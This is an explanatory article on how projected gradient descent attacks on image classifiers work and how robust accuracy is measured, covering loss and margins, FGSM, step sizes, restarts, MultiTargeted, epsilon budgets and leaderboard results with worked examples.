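# How PGD adversarial attacks work, and why they can fail against a poorly trained classifier

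## What is an adversarial attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to the picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers use these attacks to measure how vulnerable a classifier is to such changes. Their standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the pixels in many small steps while keeping the picture within a set distance of the original.

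The result of an attack can be hard to interpret. If PGD causes few new errors in a classifier that was not very accurate, the classifier may be robust, meaning that no small change would make it err. It may also have had few correct answers to lose, or the search may have missed images that would have fooled it and that a better search would have found.

### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Much of the research on adversarial attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image.

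The classifier uses those numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and it picks the class with the highest logit. A lecture in Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) gives an example with three classes and a picture of a cat. The logit for cat is 3.2, and the logits for the two wrong classes are 5.1 and −1.7, so the classifier misclassifies the picture.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18 here, and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities are 0.13 for cat and 0.87 and 0.00 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, here −log(0.13) = 2.04. The loss is zero if the classifier puts all its probability on the true class, and it has no upper limit. If all the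 logits are equal, as they roughly are before training, the loss is the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes.

The margin, which also matters for attacks, is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. A negative margin means the label is wrong. For the Stanford cat, the margin is 3.2 − 5.1 = −1.9. The table compares this case with three invented variations, in which a better classifier is given the same cat image and an attacker then starts changing the pixels.

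| Case | Logits (cat first) | Margin | Probability of cat | Loss | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford CS231n's example | 3.2, 5.1, −1.7 | −1.9 | 0.13 | 2.04 | wrong |
| Better classifier, original picture (invented) | 5.1, 3.2, −1.7 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.14 | right |
| Same classifier, first change to the pixels (invented) | 4.2, 4.0, −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | right |
| Same classifier, second change (invented) | 4.0, 4.3, −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.42 | 0.86 | wrong |

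The first change more than quadruples the loss but still fails, because cat keeps the highest logit. Whether the label is right depends only on the sign of the margin. If the true class has more than half the probability (a loss below log 2, or 0.69), no other class can have more, so the label is right. If the true class has less than an equal share of the probability, some other class must have more, so the label is wrong. Between those two points, the same loss can occur with a right or a wrong label.

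### Training and attacking

Training a classifier and attacking it use the same loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents the two side by side as optimisation problems. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, the internal numbers that determine how the classifier computes its logits, to make the loss small. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture, within a set of permitted changes, to make the loss large.

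To find which way to change each pixel value, the attacker computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 3,072 numbers. If the derivative for one value were 0.5, for example, raising that value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, and lowering it by 0.01 would lower the loss by about the same amount. Computing the gradient takes little computation. Training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each weight, and the attacker only has to continue the same calculation to the pixels. The derivative is exact only at the current picture, so after a large enough change it may no longer give a useful direction.

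*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a score is the sum of all the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If every value changes by the same tiny amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change raises the score, and the total increase grows with the number of pixels. For example, suppose there are 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of size 0.01. Changing each value by 0.03 then shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.017. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that their common building blocks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Its fast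 gradient sign method takes one such step, using the signs of the input gradient to choose the direction of each change. On handwritten digits, it drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

Random noise is a poor attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared random noise with calculated changes on small digit classifiers. For one network with two hidden layers, calculated changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

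Mądry and colleagues find this weakness unsurprising. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over pictures drawn from the data, but its objective does not include the loss on the worst picture close to each of them, meaning the one with the highest loss.

Adversarial attacks are older than deep image classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. They credit Szegedy's group and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. The second group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, has the later date only in its online copy. The group's main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that computed a single score, with positive meaning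 malicious. The attack lowered the score by gradient descent, and whenever a step took the file too far from the original, the algorithm moved it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is close to PGD, with the score in place of the margin. Biggio and colleagues recommended pushing the score well below zero, since a defender could catch a file that had barely crossed by shifting the threshold a little.

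### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. For images, researchers also require the alteration to be small enough that the true label stays the same. If an attacker paints a truck over a cat, a classifier that no longer labels the image "cat" hasn't made a mistake. The epsilon budget specifies how small the alteration must be and how its size is measured.

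An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen class. In one demonstration, they altered unrelated photographs until the network labelled them all as ostriches. Researchers who measure robust accuracy usually count any error as a success for the attacker.

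Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly, as PGD requires. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and see the output, which may be the class probabilities or only the winning label. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights. An attacker without gradients can estimate them from many queries, or can train a substitute model and use images that fool it against the real target. Such images often work on the target too, to some degree. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images built against one network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a smaller one, while images built against the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger.

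Robustness is usually measured with white-box access, even though most real attackers know less about the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model which withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but that the reverse does not follow.

Definitions of an adversarial example conflict on whether the classifier must have labelled the original picture correctly, and the difference matters a good deal for weak classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues, and later Goodfellow and colleagues, start from correctly classified pictures. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers often require this but not always, and that some count any altered picture whose label differs from the original's label. The classifier mislabels the Stanford cat before any pixel is changed, so the cat cannot yield an adversarial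 example under the first definition. Under the second, an alteration that made the classifier answer "cat" would be a successful attack, even though it corrected a mistake. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust models, gives a third, formal definition. It requires only that the altered picture get a wrong label and that the alteration be a permitted one. Changing nothing is permitted, so the unaltered cat already counts against the classifier.

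### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly after the attack. Any image it mislabeled before the attack also counts as an error, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

The robust accuracy measured in an experiment is an estimate, and it differs from the true figure, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of images that the classifier gets right under *every* permitted change. There are too many permitted changes to check them all. Even if an attacker could only leave each of the 3,072 values alone or move it one step up or down, a single picture would have about 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. An efficient method that always works is also unlikely to exist,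 since Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach for large cases) even for networks with a single layer.

So researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial image, anyone can confirm the error by feeding that image to the classifier, but a failed attack shows only that the images it tried did not fool the classifier. Biggio and colleagues had already pointed out that their gradient descent could stop at a local minimum while the file was still classified as malicious, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that much larger losses may exist that PGD does not find.

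An invented example puts numbers on this. A classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and for 500 of those 900 an adversarial image exists within the permitted distance. Its true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that finds 350 of the 500 leaves 550 images standing and reports 55%. An attack with a bug that stops it from moving the pixels reports 90%, the same as the clean accuracy. The classifier is identical in all three cases. In general:

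true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Trying random changes would give a very loose bound. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

Running several attacks gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy than running one, provided that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. For one model from March 2021 with a clean accuracy of 92.23%, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 66.58%, and the model developers' own evaluation, which added a further attack, gave 66.56%. This close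 agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model is that robust, because the attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples.

Certified methods prove that no permitted change to a given image can alter its predicted label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left these methods out of the leaderboard because the bound is often far too low, especially for models that weren't trained for certification. Most models therefore have only the upper bound that an attack provides, and how tight it is depends on the attack. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is.

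## How does PGD find an adversarial image?

PGD searches for a change within the epsilon budget that makes the loss large. The most common budget limits how far each pixel value may move, by an amount ε on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image x with true label y, the attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y), where −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

Here L is the loss and δ lists the change to each pixel value. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this the inner maximisation problem. The outer problem is to find network weights that make the average of these worst-case losses small. Mądry and colleagues approach it by adversarial training, which trains a network on images that PGD has altered.

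The method predates 2017. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) credits Kurakin and colleagues with a "basic iterative method", which repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps and clipped the picture to the budget after each one. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, which usually aims to minimise a quantity. An attacker who wants a large loss runs descent on the negative of the loss.

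### One run of the attack

Let z be the current version of the picture. One PGD step replaces it as follows:

z ← Π(z + α · sign(g))

In this rule, g is the input gradient at z, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the permitted set.

A run begins with a random start, in which the attacker adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value. According to Carlini and colleagues, this is almost the only difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. They recommend trying a random start at least once, because the gradient at the original image can point in a useless direction. However, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) begin at the unaltered image in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* and still call the attack PGD.

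The attacker then computes the input gradient. The sign function turns each derivative into +1 or −1 (or, rarely, 0 when the derivative is exactly zero). Multiplying these signs by α gives the step, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount.

PGD then projects the image, which for this kind of budget means clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. With a budget of 0.06, a value that started at 0.50 and reached 0.57 after the latest step is set to 0.56. A second clip keeps the values between 0 and 1, so a value that started at 0.98 can rise only to 1, although the budget alone would allow 1.04. The two clips never conflict, because the original value satisfies both limits.

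The attacker repeats these operations for a fixed number of steps, computing a new gradient each time. If the run fails, a restart begins the search again from another random point. In pseudocode, with K steps per run and R runs:

```
best = x
repeat R times:
    z = x + random change between -ε and ε for each value
    clip z to [0, 1]
    for k = 0 to K:
        if margin(z) < margin(best):  best = z
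        if margin(best) < 0:          return best   (success)
        if k < K:
            g = gradient of the loss at z
            z = z + α · sign(g)
            clip each value of z to [x − ε, x + ε]
            clip each value of z to [0, 1]
return best                                         (no success)
```

Different implementations of PGD can give different results even with the same settings. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a library of attacks, runs three implementations on the same CIFAR-10 classifier with the same budget, step size and number of steps, and no random start. Two of them fooled the classifier on all five test images and the third on four, though five images are too few to rank the implementations.

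### Why the attack uses the sign of the gradient

The sign step follows from treating the loss as a straight line over a short distance. If s is a small change to the current picture z, then approximately:

L(z + s, y) ≈ L(z, y) + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ

Each term after the first involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each change separately. If no value may move by more than α, the most that gᵢsᵢ can contribute is α times the size of gᵢ. The attacker achieves this by moving the value up by α if its derivative is positive and down by α if it is negative, so sᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ). The predicted rise in the loss is then α times the sum of the sizes of all the derivatives. A pixel value with a tiny derivative should move as far as one with a large derivative, because moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

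Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to derive the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole budget in a single step, with α = ε. They show that for logistic regression, a two-class model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, no other change within the budget increases the loss more. On a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25.

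An L2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the two images, so changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. The best step is the gradient scaled to length α. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε.

Researchers have asked whether PGD loses anything by using only the gradient's sign, which discards information about which pixels matter most. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked seven steps of PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 65.5% after the first step, 52.8% after the second and 43.2% after the seventh. Over the same steps, the share of pixel values at the edge of the budget rose from 31.7% to 86.9%. With the raw gradient instead of its sign, only 59.1% of the values reached the edge, and robust accuracy ended at 44.5%.

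Their own variant also uses raw gradients, but it keeps a running total that may exceed the budget and clips only the copy that goes into the network. It reached 42.9%. An attack can therefore work without the sign, but the gain over ordinary PGD on this network was only 0.3 percentage points. The sign also makes the step size easier to choose. Raw input gradients are so small that Yang and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to tens of thousands, while the step sizes they tried for PGD were all between one-fifth and twice the budget.

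### A classifier on which one step is enough

An invented classifier with three pixel values and two classes shows the arithmetic. Its margin is a weighted sum:

margin = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2

For the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.70), the margin is 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.30, so the classifier labels it correctly. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the attacker should lower x₁ and x₃, whose weights are positive, and raise x₂, whose weight is negative. The budget is 0.06, the step size is 0.02, and the attack starts at the original image.

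| Step | Pixel values | Margin | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.68 | 0.18 | right |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.66 | 0.06 | right |
| 3 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.64 | −0.06 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.64 | −0.06 | wrong |

Each step lowers the margin by 0.02 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.12. At step 3, every value has changed by the maximum allowed. Step 4 would take the picture to (0.42, 0.48, 0.62), but projection returns it to where it was after step 3.

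A single FGSM step of 0.06 produces the same image, with the same margin of −0.06. The gradient of a weighted sum has the same signs everywhere, so recomputing it gives the attacker no new information. Any budget above 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05 is enough to change the label.

If the attacker in this example used the raw gradient, the values would move in proportion to their weights. With x₂ moving by 0.02 per step, x₁ would move by about 0.013 and x₃ by about 0.007. After three steps, x₁ and x₃ would not have reached the edge of the budget, so the margin would still be 0.02.

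### A classifier on which one step overshoots

In a neural network, the direction that lowers the margin can change as the image changes, so it helps to take small steps and recheck the direction after each one. Suppose, in a second invented example, that only one pixel matters and the attacker has a budget of 0.10. Let d be the distance the attacker has moved the pixel upwards. The margin is 0.11 − 2d until d reaches 0.07, where the margin is −0.03. Beyond that point, it rises with a slope of 4.

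At the original image the slope says "up", so FGSM moves the pixel up by the full 0.10. The margin there is −0.03 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.09, and the label is still right. FGSM has jumped over the pictures that would have fooled the classifier, which lie between d = 0.055 and d = 0.0775. PGD with a step of 0.02 does find one:

| Step | d | Margin | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
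| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | right |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | right |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | right |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.01 | wrong |

After step 3 the slope still points upwards, so step 4 carries the pixel past the lowest point to d = 0.08, where the classifier gives the correct label again. The slope has reversed there, so the next step moves the pixel back to 0.06, and it alternates between the two positions from then on. A run of 20 or 1,000 steps ends at d = 0.08. An attacker who checked only the final picture would record a failure, so the pseudocode keeps the best picture found so far.

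Cycles like this also occur in real attacks. Doldo and colleagues found them often when they ran PGD on adversarially trained networks, usually with the picture bouncing between points on the edge of the budget. Without momentum or randomness, the same picture always leads to the same next step, so a run that returns to an earlier picture can find nothing new, and their program stops it there. For eight of the twelve models they tested, stopping early saved about 90% or more of the steps, with exactly the same robust accuracy. For two others, it saved less than 2%.

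They also report that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries did not check for success during the run. This wastes computation, and a user who judges the attack by its last image can miss earlier successes. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the safer practice of checking for an adversarial example at every step of every restart.

Another remedy is to shrink the step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that a fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence even on easy problems, and that ordinary PGD doesn't adjust when progress stops. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues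 from the best picture so far. In the invented example, going back to d = 0.06 and halving the step to 0.01 would take the pixel to 0.07, where the margin is lowest.

Studies disagree on how much this helps in practice. Croce and Hein found that, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven models, in some cases by 11 percentage points. Such a large gap is surprising for two attacks that try to increase the same loss, and a difference in set-up may explain part of it.

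### How many steps and restarts are enough?

PGD usually fools an ordinary network within a few steps. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to change the label, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of clothing. The attack used 20 steps, a random start and three runs per image, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The network classified 91.6% of the test images correctly before the attack and none of the 10,000 correctly under attack with a budget of 0.1. Most of the failures came at the first step.

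The number of steps PGD needs is less predictable for adversarially trained networks. Across the twelve models of Doldo and colleagues, the images that PGD broke took a median of two or three steps, but the researchers note that some images need thousands. Durgule's average loss curves levelled off within 20 steps, which suggests that the typical run had finished, though an average can hide a few slow images. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing this directly by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. They say that PGD-like attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but cite a case that needed a million.

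When a run is stuck, extra steps won't help, but restarting from a random point can. If the step in the one-pixel example were 0.05, an attack from the original image would move to d = 0.05, where the margin is 0.01, then to d = 0.10, where it is 0.09, and then alternate between the two without ever succeeding. A random start shifts the positions the attack visits. For 45% of the possible starting points, one of those positions falls in the range that fools the classifier, so at least one of five randomly started runs would succeed about 95% of the time.

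For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, restarts seem to have mattered far more than steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That evaluation used only 1,000 images, so its result is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points.

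Doldo and colleagues found that restarts helped much less. They restarted PGD whenever they detected a cycle, up to a total of 500 steps per image, and robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run. The step limit allowed far fewer restarts than the 1,000 in the other evaluation, and for two of the seven models, cycles were so rare that there must have been few restarts.

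A restart is also less useful if it repeats an earlier search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes earlier work suggesting that different random starts can produce nearly identical outputs from the network, so the attack ends with similar results each time. The remedy in that earlier work is to use the first few steps to push the logits in a random direction, so the starting points differ in the network's output as well as in their pixels.

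### What Mądry and colleagues found in 2017

The case for trusting PGD came largely from experiments in the 2017 paper. Mądry and colleagues took five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the runs did not all end at the same image. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points within the budget would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one end point to another. This suggests that there are many separate peaks of similar height, in which case it hardly matters which one an attack reaches.

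From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If much higher, isolated peaks did exist, they thought gradient methods would have trouble finding them. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means using gradients but no second derivatives. A network that withstood PGD should then withstand every other first-order attack.

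They then attacked two adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% | – |
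| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | – |

FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher under FGSM than under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, 20 PGD runs of 40 steps each found more errors than one run of 100 steps.

The CIFAR-10 figure is now mainly of historical interest. Doldo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 62.0% for a model from 2019, using the same budget and up to 1,000 steps of PGD.

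The evidence for the conjecture was limited because the experiment, despite its 100,000 restarts, used only ten images. It also measured how high the loss was, which does not always determine whether the label is right. One of the paper's own results was already some evidence against the conjecture. On MNIST, a targeted attack with 40 steps and one run reduced accuracy to 92.7%, half a percentage point lower than untargeted PGD with the same number of steps and runs.

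### MultiTargeted and the limits of the conjecture

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD separately for each wrong class. Ordinary PGD pushes the picture away from the true class, which in practice often means towards whichever wrong class is closest at the moment. Each MultiTargeted run instead has the sole goal of raising one chosen wrong class's logit above the true class's. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label. It uses only gradients, so it is also a first-order attack.

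They explain the advantage of MultiTargeted with a one-pixel classifier that has three classes. To use invented numbers, suppose the true class, A, leads class B by 0.12 − d and class C by 0.12 + 2d, where d can be anything from −0.10 to 0.10. An attack that lowers the margin reduces whichever lead is smaller. If d starts above zero, the lead over B is smaller, so the attack raises d to 0.10 and stops there, with A still ahead by 0.02. If d starts below zero, the attack reduces the lead over C instead and lowers d to −0.10, where C is ahead by 0.08. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two starts have a 75% chance. MultiTargeted uses one run to target C, and that run succeeds from any start.

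This can happen even though every logit is a straight line, which is the easiest case for a gradient method. Because the strongest rival class changes partway along, the margin peaks in the middle and slopes down on both sides, but only one side leads to a wrong label.

To see how often this matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and examined those for which an adversarial input existed within the budget. Ordinary PGD with two runs found one in 96.16% of these cases, and MultiTargeted found one in all of them. Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, and it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. They also proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear classifier if it has at least one run per wrong class and the set of permitted changes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight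 line between any two of its points. The usual budgets are convex.

So ordinary PGD is not the strongest first-order attack in general. This result does not refute the conjecture if the conjecture covers only attacks that maximize the same loss as PGD, because MultiTargeted maximizes different losses. But the practical hope was that a model that resists PGD would also resist every gradient-based attack, and that does not hold even for linear models.

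The differences were smaller on real networks. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations, 180,000 per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million for MNIST, and carefully tuned ordinary PGD. They tested the attacks on models from public leaderboards run by Mądry's laboratory and the developers of TRADES, another form of adversarial training.

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
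| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's laboratory | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry's laboratory | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted found about half a percentage point more errors than ordinary PGD, and even one run per class beat hundreds of ordinary PGD restarts. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly ahead. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to how nearly linear the models are within the budget. Their proof applies to linear models, and the CIFAR-10 models are almost linear. The MNIST model is not, so more runs with a single loss help more than a separate run for each class.

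Tuning mattered at least as much as the choice between the two attacks. The TRADES leaderboard listed an accuracy of 56.53% under a 1,000-step attack, and 20 runs of a tuned version of PGD, each with only 50 steps, lowered it to 54.05%. In their experience, the popular settings, sign steps with a fixed size of about a tenth of the perturbation budget, were not the best choice for any model they had tested over the previous year.

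Missing even a few adversarial images can change which of two models looks more robust. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made a network with added "denoising" blocks look more robust than the same network without them, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack could reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network. Ordinary PGD is most likely to move towards a class it can't reach when few classes are reachable.

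## What does the epsilon budget decide?

PGD searches only the images that the epsilon budget allows, so a robust accuracy means little unless the budget is reported with it. The same network can keep almost all its correct answers under one budget and lose almost all of them under another. To state a budget, a researcher has to give the limit, the norm (the rule for measuring the size of a change) and the scale of the pixel values.

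### What the two common norms allow

The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") measures a change by the largest amount that any single value moves. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by as many as 8 of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 0.031. Researchers call the set of permitted images a ball, although for this norm it is a box.

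The L2 norm, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows one value to move by 0.5, which is half the full range, four values to move by 0.25 each, or all 3,072 to move by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. Moving every value by 8/255, as an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, gives an L2 length of 1.74, far outside the L2 budget. Each budget therefore allows some changes that exceed the other.

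How much an L2 budget lets each value change also depends on the size of the image. ImageNet pictures usually enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over those values changes each one by only a third of a brightness step. An L∞ budget allows the same change to each value at any resolution.

To test a robustness claim, an attack has to use the same norm as the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that fools it with L∞ changes below 0.1 would be informative but would not refute the claim. On a 28 × 28 image of a digit, changing every pixel value by 0.1 gives an L2 change of 2.8, almost twice the stated limit.

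Neither norm matches human perception well. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn some values from black to white, which exceeds any of the usual L∞ budgets, but people would still read the same digit. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are a poor model of real attackers, but defend using them because they are precise and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

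### The usual budgets and the current standings

For MNIST, the usual L∞ budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, though some papers use 0.1. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, and for ImageNet 4/255. Papers that keep pixel values between 0 and 255 write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8. Others round it to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255, a difference too small to matter much. RobustBench marks seven entries in its CIFAR-10 table that used the rounded figure.

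For each budget, the table shows the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench in spring 2026 and the same model's clean accuracy. The last column gives the average over all the robust models listed, taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the 186 entries. RobustBench has no table for MNIST. CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Data set | Budget | Clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
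| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 46.69% |

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% under either budget. An ordinary ImageNet network has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so the best result has risen by almost 30 percentage points since then. The current leader is a very large network whose training data includes 300 million added synthetic images.

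Sources disagree about which CIFAR-10 model ranks first. Bunzel's survey ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which puts MeanSparse first with 75.28%. But RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks, and one of these lowered MeanSparse to 73.10%, which puts it second, behind a model with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists the 73.71% model first. The newest models in these tables date from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

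### When the budget is too large

Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for reporting 70% accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can turn any picture into the same grey rectangle. The classifier has to give that rectangle some label, which is wrong for pictures of every other class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't be above 10%.

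The reported 70% must therefore reflect a weak attack. The earlier paper used only FGSM, which moves each value by the whole budget and so overshoots the grey picture.

Even a budget well below 0.5 can be too large. Suppose two pictures of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both, so whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. For example, if a particular 4 and a particular 9 differed by at most 0.4 in every pixel value, no classifier could withstand all attacks with a budget of 0.2 on both.

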